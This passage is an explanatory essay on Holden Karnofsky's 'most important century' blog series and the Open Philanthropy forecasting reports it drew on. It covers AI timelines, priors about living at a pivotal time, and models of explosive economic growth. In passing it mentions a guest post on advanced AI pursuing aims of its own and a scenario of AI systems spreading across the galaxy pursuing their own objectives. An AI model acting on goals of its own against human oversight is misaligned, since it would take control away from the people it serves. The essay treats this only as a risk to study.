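# Holden Karnofsky's "Most Important Century" Series and the Open Philanthropy AI Reports It Popularised

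## The series, its author and the reports it drew on

The "most important century" series consists of eleven posts that Holden Karnofsky published on his blog, Cold Takes, between July and September 2021. He argues that the 21st century could be the most important in human history, because people may build AI systems that speed up science and technology enough to bring about a deeply unfamiliar future within decades. The posts condense hundreds of pages of technical research for lay readers. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the grantmaking organisation Karnofsky helped run, produced most of that research.

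In the roadmap to the *"Most important century" series* on Cold Takes, Karnofsky estimated that "transformative AI" had more than a 10% chance of arriving by 2036, about a 50% chance by 2060 and about a two-thirds chance by 2100.

### Karnofsky and Open Philanthropy

Karnofsky came to AI from charity evaluation. In 2007 he and Elie Hassenfeld, a colleague at the investment firm Bridgewater Associates, founded GiveWell, which looks for charities with good evidence that they help people in poor countries, for instance by handing out bed nets against malaria. GiveWell belongs to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible with a given amount of money or time. Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, and it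 took bigger risks than GiveWell did. In 2021 Karnofsky was its co-chief executive. (It has gone by the name Coefficient Giving since November 2025, by which time Karnofsky was working at the AI company Anthropic.)

In a 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation in the same movement, Karnofsky attributed his move from bed nets to AI to a habit of asking whether he could help still more. He began with people dying of malaria, went on to animals in factory farms, and ended up worrying about people who do not exist yet, some of whom might be made of software.

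When Open Philanthropy was preparing to make AI risk a major priority, Karnofsky (2016) explained in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that the ranking depended on transformative AI having a real chance of arriving within 20 years. Without that belief, he wrote, AI would probably still have been a focus area, but a lower-ranked one. He also found little outside work to rely on. Surveys of AI researchers existed, but he thought the respondents were mostly giving off-the-cuff answers, without trying to break the question into parts that someone could investigate. The sums at stake were large. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a review of the best known of the reports, put the foundation's resources at $20 billion, probably most of the money in AI safety.

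Karnofsky said the organisation was basing these decisions on whiteboard sessions, private conversations and circulating Google Docs. He told 80,000 Hours that this "felt very unhealthy", because sceptics could not see the reasoning and criticise it. There was also too much to explain in conversation, so Open Philanthropy set up a project called "worldview investigations", whose staff wrote up the most important parts of the belief in full technical detail.

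### The posts

Karnofsky announced a series of about ten pieces in Cold Takes' *First Post* (2021). The first, *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild* (2021), appeared on 13 July. From August the posts came out roughly weekly, and the audio version of the last, *Call To Vigilance*, appeared on the Cold Takes (2021) podcast feed on 15 September.

The posts follow the order of the argument. The first three (the opener, *The Duplicator* and *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*) concern where humanity might eventually end up: a stable civilisation spread across the galaxy, perhaps made up of digital people, meaning hypothetical conscious persons who exist as software and can be copied, sped up or reset. In *This Can't Go On* and *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, Karnofsky argues that this future may be closer than "eventually" suggests, describing how economic growth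 has accelerated over history and how AI could make it accelerate again. A guest post then discusses why advanced AI might pursue aims of its own. The next four posts, on timing, cover how high the burden of proof should be, whether visible progress in AI is any guide, the "biological anchors" forecasting method, and the state of expert opinion. The final two discuss what anyone should do in response.

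The roadmap also lists six supplements, two of which have "weak point" in their titles. One, *Weak point in "most important century"*, published on 28 October 2021, discusses how complete automation would have to be for the argument to work. Karnofsky (2021) said he then saw this as the weakest point in the series. The other concerns lock-in, a state in which key features of a society, such as who rules it, are fixed indefinitely.

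On 23 September Karnofsky published *Key sources for the "most important century" series* (2021), a reading list arranged by post. The next day he published Cold Takes' *The "most important century" blog post series*, a page that summarises the series in five points and offers the text as blog posts, a podcast, a free e-book or a Kindle edition for 99 cents, the lowest price Amazon would let him set. The series is also available as a printable PDF, Cold Takes' *The Most Important Century*, which runs to more than 200 pages and includes the supplements, plus one extra, as appendices.

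### Transformative AI and PASTA

Karnofsky gives the event he forecasts a loose definition and a tighter one. Loosely, it is the arrival of transformative AI, which *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* defines as "AI powerful enough to bring us into a new, qualitatively different future". His examples of earlier changes on that scale are, in chronological order, the emergence of humans, the Agricultural Revolution and the Industrial Revolution.

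The more specific term is PASTA (Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement), which means AI that can do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. PASTA could be one system or many systems with different jobs, as long as no part of the research requires a human. Karnofsky introduced the word partly to avoid "artificial general intelligence", which he thinks carries unnecessary baggage. A system that automated research would be enough for his argument, even if it lacked many human abilities.

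Open Philanthropy had used the first term for years, with more detail attached. In the 2016 post Karnofsky defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He then gave a longer version under which any one of the following would do:

- AI that could perform all the functions of human scientists, unaided, in developing a technology that drives such a transition.
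- AI that could do, unaided and at about the cost of human labour, the work that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages.
- A technology built around AI itself, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that becomes the main driver of such a transition.

PASTA is close to the first of these. The longer version gave readers a way to judge later whether what it described had happened. Karnofsky's one-line 2021 definition does not, and two readers complained about this in 2022. In *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, Simon and Vasco pointed out that the forecasts he draws on are of different things. One concerns machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Another concerns AI that would raise world economic growth to 20–30% a year if people used it wherever it was profitable. A third concerns programs that match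 humans at virtually any cognitive task for no more money.

Karnofsky addressed this in a footnote. He wrote that all these targets are at least as demanding as PASTA, so PASTA should, if anything, arrive sooner than the forecasts suggest, and that he did not think the difference mattered much. Simon and Vasco mostly accepted the first claim but wanted a reason for the second. They had a point, because if AI can automate research well before it can do everything else, a forecast for "everything else" could be many years too late for PASTA.

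### The reports behind the posts

Seven pieces of research carry most of the weight. Ajeya Cotra, a senior researcher at Open Philanthropy, wrote the one that Cold Takes names as the main factor in Karnofsky's specific forecasts: Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated when it will be affordable to train transformative AI, using quantities from biology as reference points. Her colleague Joe Carlsmith supplied an estimate of the brain's computing power in 2020. Tom Davidson wrote two reports in 2021, one on explosive growth, which he defined as growth of the world economy by more than 30% a year, and one on "semi-informative priors", that is, on what to expect from AI research if one knows only its most basic history. David Roodman modelled the very long run of economic growth in 2020, and Luke Muehlhauser had looked back at old AI predictions in 2016. The exception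 to the in-house pattern is a survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues (2017), *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*

| Report | Author and date | Question | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | Cotra, July 2020 (draft) | When will it be affordable to train transformative AI? | Machine learning researchers; reviews public |
| Brain computation | Carlsmith, 2020 | How much computing power would match a human brain? | No published reviews; notes of more than 20 conversations with experts are public |
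| Explosive growth | Davidson, 2021 | Could the world economy grow by more than 30% a year by 2100? | Economists; reviews public |
| Semi-informative priors | Davidson, 2021 | What should one expect from only the years, researchers and computation spent on AI so far? | Academics who work on probability and uncertainty; reviews public |
| Human trajectory | Roodman, 2020 | Where does the long-run trend in economic growth lead? | None, though much of its analysis reappears in the explosive growth report |
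| Past AI forecasts | Muehlhauser, 2016 | Did earlier predictions about AI overshoot, and should that lower today's? | None |
| Survey of AI researchers | Grace and colleagues, 2017 | When do researchers expect machines to outperform humans at every task? | Not an Open Philanthropy report |

Open Philanthropy's own staff wrote its reports on when transformative AI would come, and then, as Karnofsky writes in *AI Timelines*, "we commissioned external expert reviews". In the same post, he reminds readers that he is co-CEO of the organisation behind many of the reports. The post's summary table links to nine in-depth pieces, six of which Simon and Vasco counted as Open Philanthropy's own.

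The most important report, Cotra's on AI timelines, was still unfinished when she posted it in September 2020. Cotra recalls in *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* that she worked on it mainly between May 2019 and July 2020. It ran to more than 200 pages with its appendices, according to the research group Epoch AI. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra (2020) warned that it might well contain errors and did not yet reflect Open Philanthropy's view. She asked people not to spread it widely in forms such as a key graphic on Twitter. Less than a year later, Karnofsky devoted a post to its method, written for people who would never open the report.

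### The 2016 estimate

On 6 May 2016, before any of these reports except Muehlhauser's existed, Karnofsky wrote that transformative AI had at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years, or by 2036. In the series, he put the chance by 2036 at "more than 10%".

The earlier estimate was based on much less material. It came mainly from many discussions with Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, young machine learning researchers whom Karnofsky described as close friends he had met through GiveWell and effective altruism. With a few others, they listed "core open problems", kinds of human reasoning that AI researchers had not yet reproduced. The list did not seem especially long to them, and nothing on it clearly required many major breakthroughs or decades of trial and error. Their combined personal estimates suggested a probability of 10% or more within 20 years.

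Karnofsky checked this against a 2014 survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, in which leading researchers' median date for a 10% chance of human-level AI was 2024 and their mean date was 2034. He also concluded from Muehlhauser's review that researchers had badly overestimated the pace of AI in at least one period, before the mid-1970s, and had been fairly cautious since. He called his 10% estimate only "moderately robust", but he was highly confident that a thorough investigation would arrive at 1% or more. He did not expect the post to convince outsiders, because so much of the evidence was in undocumented conversations.

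So the reports tested a view that Open Philanthropy's leadership already held. Karnofsky writes in the series that he and some colleagues had suspected for several years that the hypothesis was true, and wanted to look for fatal flaws "before acting on it too much". They had already acted on it to some degree, since the 2016 post announced a major funding priority.

People who already believe a claim can still test it fairly if the test could go against them, and here it could have, at least in part. Davidson's report on priors arrived at 8% by 2036, a little under Karnofsky's 10%, and Open Philanthropy published it. The biological anchors report is a less independent check. Cotra notes that it "emerged from discussions" with two technical advisers, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei. Amodei was by then Karnofsky's brother-in-law, and his judgement had helped to produce the 10% estimate in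 2016. Cotra adds that the project broadened considerably afterwards and that the conclusions are her own. Even so, agreement between her report and the 2016 estimate is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources would be.

The match is also less exact than it looks. Suppose the chance in 2016 had been exactly 10%, spread evenly over the 20 years. After five years without transformative AI, the remaining 15 should hold only about 7.6%, so a 2021 forecast of "more than 10% by 2036" is slightly more bullish. The difference matters little, since both figures are floors and the definition had shifted in between. The reports clearly added the rest of the curve, 50% by 2060 and two-thirds by 2100, for which the 2016 post has no counterpart. It is less clear how Karnofsky got from the reports to those numbers. Simon and Vasco found his forecast consistent with the sources but asked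 him to state what weight he gave to each. Karnofsky reported that he believed the hypothesis more strongly after the exercise than before it.

### Why Karnofsky wrote it

The reports were public, so critics could finally examine the reasoning, but they were dense, and nobody who read only one or two would see how they fitted together. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that Open Philanthropy was making very big decisions based on a belief, that he could not point anyone to a single clear statement of it, and that this was "driving me crazy". He also thought the organisation was held back by how few people saw the world as it did, and that something readable might help.

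Karnofsky claimed almost no originality for the series. In the acknowledgements on Cold Takes, he credits the Open Philanthropy team and years of discussion among effective altruists and rationalists, and traces much of his thinking to Carl Shulman, Amodei and Christiano. He wanted readers to take more notice of the possibility that this is the most important century, which he thought got far too little attention, or failing that, to offer criticism good enough to change his mind.

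## How the claim is defined and whether it is too improbable to believe

Karnofsky uses "most important century" in two senses. In the first, this is the century in which humans as we know them stop being the main force in world events, and so the last in which they can shape what replaces them. Digital people might come to outnumber ordinary humans, AI systems might spread across the galaxy pursuing their own objectives, or civilisation might end. In the second, more ambitious sense, whatever replaces humans builds civilisations that have fixed values and fill the galaxy for billions of years, and enough of those values are fixed this century to make it the most important one for all intelligent life in the galaxy.

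The less ambitious reading is relative to a species. Karnofsky suggests that chimpanzees may have had their most important century while humans were first emerging. He also admits that he uses the phrase partly for effect, calling it "a wake-up call about how high the stakes seem to be" in *Some additional detail on what I mean by "most important century"*. If something still more remarkable happened five billion years from now, he would think the series had been right about what mattered, even though its label was wrong.

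Karnofsky reaches the probabilities in three steps. He gives PASTA a two-thirds chance of arriving by 2100, based mainly on the biological anchors report. If it arrives, he sees at least a 50% chance that the human-run world ends soon afterwards. If that happens, he sees at least a 50% chance that whatever is then in charge can create a stable, galaxy-wide civilisation.

- Last chance to shape the move away from a human-run world: 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, or about 33%.
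- Century that fixes the galaxy's future: 2/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/6, or about 17%.

In *Forecasting transformative AI: what's the burden of proof?* (2021), Karnofsky rounds the two results to a range of 15–30%. Both halves are minimums, so the products are too, and his range is if anything slightly lower than they imply. But the halves are much less certain than the two-thirds, and he says he means them only as rough indications. Replacing each half with one in five would give 13% and under 3%.

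### One century among millions

Even 15% is a startling number for a claim of this kind, and Karnofsky writes that the claim's wildness was probably the biggest reason he resisted the argument for years. The objection is that only one century can be the most important, and there are many candidates. Humans have existed for between 50,000 and 5 million years, depending on who counts as human, or 500 to 50,000 centuries. If the future is about as long as the past, there will be 1,000 to 100,000 centuries in all. So before looking at any evidence, one should give this century a starting probability (a "prior") of between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. In the galactic version, civilisation lasts billions of years, which contain tens of millions of centuries, so the prior drops below 1 in 10 million.

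William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and one of the founders of effective altruism, had worked this objection out in detail before the series appeared. MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, takes his title from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who believed that the next few centuries would be the most important in human history. (Karnofsky is among the people MacAskill thanks for particular influence on the paper.)

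MacAskill wants a definition that helps altruists decide whether to spend their money now or invest it for later. He therefore measures how "influential" a time is by how much good one could expect to do by spending a given amount then. Money that earns 5% a year after inflation grows 17,000-fold in 200 years, so the case for waiting is strong unless the present is very unusual. He tests the hypothesis that people alive today are among the very most influential of the astronomical number of people who will ever live.

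His prior comes from the self-sampling assumption, the principle that people should reason, before looking at the evidence, as if they were a random draw from everyone who will ever exist. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, the chance of being among the million most influential is one in a million trillion, about the same as being dealt three royal flushes in a row. If only a hundred trillion people are still to come, the chance is one in 100 million.

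The usual measure of the strength of evidence is the Bayes factor, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Raising the probability from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 takes a Bayes factor of about 10 million. MacAskill notes that a randomised trial that just reaches statistical significance supplies a factor of about 3, and that statisticians call 100 "decisive". The case for a coming AI transition consists of informal arguments about events that have not happened yet, and he cannot see why anyone should weigh them millions of times more heavily than a good trial.

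MacAskill also finds the claim "fishy", which is different from unlikely. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards is extremely improbable, but only a suspicious one, such as perfect order, is a good reason to conclude that nobody shuffled the pack. In the same way, someone who concludes that they live at the most important moment in history should suspect their reasoning. His best example is Li Si, a Chinese adviser of the third century BC, who urged his ruler to conquer the rival states because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages".

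In an earlier version, the 2019 post *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, MacAskill put numbers on this. Perhaps one century in a hundred would have looked like the hinge of history to the people living through it, for example during the birth of Christianity, the Reformation or the world wars. If so, appearing to be at the hinge gives a Bayes factor of at most 100, which raises a prior of 1 in 100,000 to at most about 1 in 1,000.

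MacAskill also makes an argument that does not depend on priors. An educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms, had no modern science, and saw slavery as part of the natural order. They would have done better to pass their money on to us than to spend it on their own idea of a good future. Even since 1970, people have learned much about which risks matter. If knowledge keeps growing, people in later centuries will be better placed than we are to use money well, and the most influential people have probably not been born yet.

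### What the critics replied

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, thinks MacAskill has misidentified what is improbable. *Thoughts on whether we're living at the most influential time in history* (Shlegeris 2020) points out that anyone who expects a vast future already believes something wildly improbable, that they were born near its beginning. About 100 billion people have lived so far. If a trillion trillion people will ever live, the chance of being among the first 100 billion is 1 in 10 trillion. If a tenth of those 100 billion are alive now, living in the decisive century is only about ten times less likely than that. A person who applies MacAskill's prior strictly should doubt that they are early, and conclude that humanity has a short future or that they live in a simulation. But once someone accepts that they are early, it is not very surprising that early times matter a great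 deal, because everyone still lives on one planet and a single catastrophe could reach them all.

Shlegeris adds that money invested early grows for longer, so if investing over long periods works, it gives early people enormous influence. A prior that rules out early people being so influential therefore also counts against long-term investing, the strategy MacAskill wants to recommend.

MacAskill's paper responds to several other objections, which came from comments under the 2019 post. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a different prior, which favours earlier people. MacAskill calls this a red herring. He agrees that there are reasons to expect early people to matter more, but thinks they belong with the evidence, and he objects that Ord's prior gives different answers depending on which people one counts. Greg Lewis argued that, for practical purposes, we need only compare ourselves with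 people to whom we could pass resources, perhaps those of the next thousand years. MacAskill accepts that this comparison is what matters for action and that the restricted claim is far more plausible. He still thinks it unlikely, though an even prior over those ten centuries would give this one a chance of 1 in 10.

Andreas Mogensen, a philosopher at the same Oxford institute, later found a problem in the mathematics. In *The hinge of history hypothesis*, Mogensen (2022) points out that MacAskill's hypothesis assumes survival, because it is about a civilisation that one day spreads to the stars. Parfit's worry was that humanity might not survive. To include that possibility, the calculation has to allow for uncertainty about the total number of present and future people. Call that number N, counted in millions. The prior probability that we are among the million most influential of them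 is the average of 1/N over the possible futures, which can be very different from 1 divided by the average N. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the present 7.7 billion people are the last. That possibility alone contributes 0.1 × 1/7,700, or about 1 in 77,000, which is more than ten trillion times MacAskill's figure of one in a million trillion.

The effect is even stronger if one counts centuries. If there is a 10% chance that this century is the last, the prior probability that it is the most influential of those remaining is at least 10%, because there would be no later centuries to compare it with. This helps Karnofsky's claim in its less ambitious sense, which includes the end of civilisation, but not in its galactic sense, which requires a long future, as MacAskill's hypothesis does.

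Mogensen also doubts the argument from growing knowledge. MacAskill compares how much good people could do by spending at different times, but people are choosing between spending and investing. If both have become more effective at the same pace, the trend is no reason to wait. This seems right, and it makes MacAskill's case for patience much weaker than his example of 1600 suggests.

### The view from the galaxy

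Karnofsky's own answer, like Shlegeris's, begins with how early we are. In the Cold Takes post *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild*, he draws the history of the galaxy on a straight timeline, from the beginning of life to a point more than a billion years ahead, when spacecraft from Earth might have finished settling it. He believes settlement could begin soon after a productivity explosion this century, which would put us at the very start of the small part of that timeline in which a nearly empty galaxy fills up.

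He then considers two people who find this absurd. One, whom he calls conservative, agrees that humanity will eventually settle the galaxy but thinks the technology will take 500 years, or even 100,000, with civilisations rising and falling in between. Even the longer delay would be too short to see on the timeline. If the timeline covers 15 billion years in 1,500 pixels, each pixel stands for 10 million years, and 100,000 years takes up a hundredth of a pixel. The conservative view therefore also implies that we live at an astonishing time.

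The sceptic thinks humanity will never settle the galaxy, because space settlement may be impossible, nobody may want it, or humanity may destroy itself first. Karnofsky gives such possibilities a combined probability of more than 50%, but he thinks calling them overwhelmingly likely would itself take wild confidence. He argues that every view is wild because expansion looks feasible and yet the galaxy looks empty, a puzzle known as the Fermi paradox. He thinks the best-supported explanation is that intelligent life is extremely rare, which would mean that we have already passed the hardest steps towards a galactic civilisation. Signs of intelligence elsewhere would make him much more doubtful that humanity will expand, since whatever had stopped other species would probably stop us as well.

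This works quite well as a reply to "nobody could live at such a special time", but it does not show that this century is special. Karnofsky concedes that the conservative view "doesn't have the same urgency for our generation in particular". This concession is important because even a delay too small to see on the chart would change what people should do. If the transition is 1,000 centuries away, MacAskill's advice to build up resources and knowledge looks sensible, and work on AI safety today looks premature.

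Karnofsky tries to keep some of the urgency by suggesting that even tiny effects on the world of 100,000 years from now could be magnified to a galactic scale. This conflicts with his argument elsewhere that earlier centuries do not count as more important than ours because their effects on the transition were too chaotic and unpredictable compared with those of people close to it. If the transition is 100,000 years off, the same is true of our effects. The timeline supports the importance of the era, but the case for acting now has to come from evidence about timing.

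### From 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1,000

The timeline gives Karnofsky a better prior. Human civilisation is only about 10,000 years old and has already produced computers and space probes, so it seems odd to spread the chance of a galactic launch evenly over billions of years. Karnofsky suggests assuming either that the launch will come in the next 100,000 years (1,000 centuries) or that it has a 10% chance of coming in the next 10,000 years (100 centuries). Either assumption gives each century in that period about a 1 in 1,000 chance. He says this is "still ~100x off" from his own numbers, so a burden of proof remains.

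The remark is a little generous to him. Going from 0.1% to 15–30% multiplies the probability by 150 to 300, but the evidence must be stronger than that because Bayes factors multiply odds. Moving from 0.1% to 15% takes a Bayes factor of about 175, and reaching 30% takes about 430. Both exceed 100, which MacAskill reports as the mark of decisive evidence. The 100,000-year version also mistakenly treats the launch as certain, when Karnofsky has just given it less than an even chance. Correcting this lowers the prior to below 1 in 2,000. The version with a 10% chance in 10,000 years does not have this problem.

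Still, MacAskill reaches a surprisingly similar conclusion. *Some initial thoughts on "Are We Living At The Hinge Of History"?* laments that the paper gives no real figures for his prior and his final view, but one of his concessions implies a figure. MacAskill regards today's rapid economic growth, which cannot last for many thousands of years, as the best argument that the present is special. He writes that anyone who thinks it even 10% likely that the most influential time falls in a period of fast growth should assign at least 10% probability to our being within the most influential 10,000 years. Dividing that 10% evenly among 100 centuries gives each a probability of 1 in 1,000.

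So the billions of years have little bearing on the disagreement, which is about which of the next hundred or so centuries matters most. Karnofsky thinks AI singles out this one, while MacAskill thinks nothing clearly does. Combining Karnofsky's prior of 1 in 1,000 with the full Bayes factor of 100 that MacAskill allowed in 2019 gives a probability of about 9%. This may count some of the evidence twice, since the prior already reflects our being early, but 9% is still far higher than the astronomically small probability in the original objection.

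Karnofsky also objects more generally to arguments of this type. Presumably some people, at some time, will live in the most important century, and he distrusts any rule of reasoning that would reliably lead them to deny it. This is a fair objection to refusing to consider the claim at all. MacAskill would reply that a rule leading people to accept the claim would also have convinced Li Si that he lived in the most important century.

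### A prior from the history of AI research

The count of centuries leaves out the fact that people are now trying to build AI and began only recently. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), a report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson tries to estimate how much that fact alone should change our expectations. He imagines someone who went into isolation when AI research began and has since received one update a year, giving the years of effort so far, the researchers and computing power used, and whether anyone has succeeded. He then works out what this person should expect.

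The method derives from the work of the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it has risen every day so far. His rule gives a 1/(N + 2) chance that an unbroken run of N days ends on the next day. For AI, the run consists of years without success. But taken literally, the rule implies a 50% chance of success in the field's first year, which is far too high for such an ambitious technology. Davidson therefore sets the chance of success on the first trial separately and lowers it after each failure.

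Take a first-trial probability of 1 in 300, and start the clock in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop from which researchers usually date the field. After n failed years, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(300 + n). By 2021 there had been 65 failures, so the chance for the following year was 1/365, then 1/366 and so on. The chance of failing in all of the next 15 years is

364/365 × 365/366 × … × 378/379 = 364/379, or about 96%.

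That leaves about a 4% chance of success by 2036. Sixty-five years of failure have cut the annual chance only from 1/300 to 1/365. The choice of first-trial probability matters much more. The same calculation gives 8% if that probability is 1/100 and 1.4% if it is 1/1,000.

Davidson's best guess is higher than 4% because he counts trials not only by year but also by the work researchers put in and the computing power they use, both of which had been growing quickly. As a hypothetical example, if the next 15 years contained as much research as the previous 65, counting by research effort would give another 65 trials instead of 15, and the formula would give 65/429, or about 15%. Davidson weighs the different definitions of a trial together and arrives at an 8% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Open Philanthropy's *Report on Semi-informative Priors for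 AI timelines* defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and at no greater cost.

| By | Counting years only, first-trial probability 1/300 | Davidson's best guess for AGI (range) | Karnofsky's forecast for transformative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | 4% | 8% (1–18%) | more than 10% |
| 2060 | 10% | 13% (3–25%) | about 50% |
| 2100 | 18% | 20% (5–35%) | about 67% |

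Measuring effort by research or computation instead of years also makes the estimate less sensitive to the start date. Nearly all research and computation is recent, so the estimate changes little even if humanity has in effect been trying to build thinking machines since civilisation began 10,000 years ago. If effort were measured in years, that start date would reduce the chance of success by 2036 to about 0.15%.

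Karnofsky passes on the isolation story, the best guesses with their ranges, and the point about start dates. He leaves out the formula and therefore the first-trial probability. This probability is the most important thing for a sceptic to know about, because it is a judgement that cannot be derived from the record of failure, and the answer changes almost in proportion to it. He also leaves out several of Davidson's extensions. One assumes that AGI requires a number of separate achievements, which makes early success less likely. Another starts with several versions of the model and shifts weight away from those that predicted success by now. A third reserves some probability for AGI being impossible. The wide ranges that Karnofsky reports give lay readers a fair idea of how much uncertainty there is, but not of where it comes from.

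Karnofsky describes Davidson's probabilities as lower than his own but "not much lower", and concludes that the burden of proof is not enormous. The description is accurate for 2036, but Karnofsky's forecasts for 2060 and 2100 are more than three times as high as Davidson's. His conclusion still holds, because moving from Davidson's forecasts to Karnofsky's takes a Bayes factor of about 7 for 2060 (13% to 50%) and 8 for 2100 (20% to two-thirds). Good evidence about the cost and progress of AI could plausibly supply a factor of that size, whereas a factor of several hundred would be much harder to justify.

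If Davidson's 20% replaces the two-thirds at the start of Karnofsky's chain of probabilities, the chance that this century determines the galaxy's future is 5%, fifty times the figure from counting centuries. But this 5% still depends on the chain's other two probabilities, each one half, which a history of AI research cannot support. A sceptic can accept every number in Davidson's report and still expect AGI to be one large upheaval among many, with plenty of equally important centuries to follow. To rule that out, Karnofsky needs a reason to think that automating research would make the world change far faster than it ever has.

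## The argument from economic history that growth could explode

Karnofsky's reason for thinking growth could explode comes from growth economics, and he first explains it without AI. In *The Duplicator*, he imagines a machine borrowed from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes*. One person walks in and two identical people walk out, both with the original's memories and skills. Each copy costs money to make, but the number of copies is unlimited. Copies of Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for the gene-editing tool CRISPR, could run all the experiments she has no time for.

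The larger effect comes from a feedback loop. An economy's output depends on how many people work, how much capital they have (machines, energy and so on) and how productive they are. People's ideas raise productivity, and for most of history the extra output fed more children, who grew up and had ideas of their own. Karnofsky illustrates this with two people who have food for two. Each has an idea that doubles the harvest, which gives food for eight. The eight people in the next generation each have an idea that raises the harvest by only half, but together these ideas give food for a third generation of about 205 people (8 × 1.5^8).

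The demographic transition broke the loop. From the late nineteenth century, people in the richer countries had fewer children as they grew wealthier, so extra output raised incomes instead of population. Growth stopped accelerating and settled at a few per cent a year. A Duplicator would restore the loop, because copies would not have to be born and raised. In Karnofsky's worked example, 100 people make one unit of goods each, it takes ten units to make one copy, and productivity rises 5% a year. Output grows by 15.5% in the first year, 16.0% in the second and 16.6% in the third, and growth keeps accelerating until his spreadsheet can no longer handle the figures. When he makes the population grow by a fixed percentage instead, the spreadsheet can handle about 1,000 years of growth.

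Karnofsky adds in a footnote that good ideas may get harder to find, in which case extra people speed up technology only if their number grows faster than the difficulty.

### Why accelerating growth reaches infinity

Let Y be the world's yearly output and t the time in years. The simplest equation in which growth speeds up as the economy gets bigger is

dY/dt = aY^(1+B)

Dividing both sides by Y gives the growth rate, g = aY^B. If B is zero, the growth rate is constant, which is ordinary exponential growth. If B is 0.5, the growth rate doubles every time the economy quadruples.

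For any positive B, output becomes infinite at a definite date. When Y rises by 1%, g rises by about B%, so the growth rate itself grows at the rate B × g. This means that 1/g falls by exactly B every year. Anything that falls by the same amount each year eventually reaches zero, and when 1/g reaches zero, g is infinite. The wait, starting from today's growth rate, is

1/(B × g) years.

With growth of 3% and B = 0.5, that is 1/(0.5 × 0.03), or about 67 years.

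| Years from now | Growth rate | Size of economy (today = 1) | Size with steady 3% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 4.3% | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 40 | 7.5% | 6.3 | 3.3 |
| 60 | 30% | 100 | 6.0 |
| 66 | 300% | 10,000 | 7.2 |

For the first 20 years the two economies look much alike, and nearly all the difference appears in the last ten. No real economy can become infinite, so Karnofsky takes the result to mean that growth would become as fast as physics allows and then run into limits.

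### Roodman's twelve thousand years

In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) asked whether history follows this kind of curve. He compiled estimates of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, from 10,000 BCE to 2019. The series starts at $1.6 billion (4 million people living on $400 a year each) and ends at $73.6 trillion, in 1990 dollars.

In 1960, long before Roodman, the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted such a curve to world population and announced, evidently as a joke, that population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. But population growth peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and had fallen by half by the time Roodman wrote, because rising output no longer led to faster population growth.

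Roodman's main innovation was to include chance. A plague or an early invention changes the size of the economy, which changes how fast it grows afterwards, so one shock can shift the takeoff by thousands of years. He took the mathematics from finance, where economists use it to model random price movements. The technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), adds a constant rate of depreciation and a random term to the equation above.

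The best fit has B = 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. When Roodman simulated 10,000 histories starting in 10,000 BCE, actual output stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations. Running the model forward from 2019, he got a median date of 2047 for infinite output, give or take 16 years, and a chance of about 1 in 10^69 of never reaching it. He had hoped that adding randomness would make infinite output possible rather than inevitable, but it made almost no difference.

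These figures assume that the model is right, and Roodman gives several reasons to doubt it. Other versions of the data put the median date anywhere from 2041 to 2060, and a fit to population alone puts it at 2175. If the series starts a million years ago, the model implies a 98% chance that humanity never takes off. The model also fits the industrial revolution poorly. When Roodman used only data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of his simulations. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even after he added the earlier years to the data. Every figure since 1990 is on the low side. Roodman concludes that the nineteenth century probably broke with the past, and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than the model predicts.

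This affects the 2047 date. A curve with B = 0.55 that reaches infinity in 2047 must already have been growing at about 6.5% a year in 2019. But in Roodman's data the economy doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is about 3.7% a year. Starting from that rate in 2019, the same curve would take about 50 years to reach infinity, which moves the date to the late 2060s.

Roodman does not take the infinity literally either. When he added natural resources to a version of the model and let production use them up, the simulated economy took off and then collapsed. He thinks his results suggest that the human economy is unstable over the long run. If the old pattern continues, he expects some kind of explosion, most plausibly through AI, but he does not claim to know whether most technological progress is still to come. Karnofsky repeats the projection of infinite growth this century, explains that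 infinity is an abstraction, and mentions in footnotes an "open debate" about the curve. He leaves out the model's poor fit to the nineteenth century and the simulated collapse.

### One long acceleration or a few jumps

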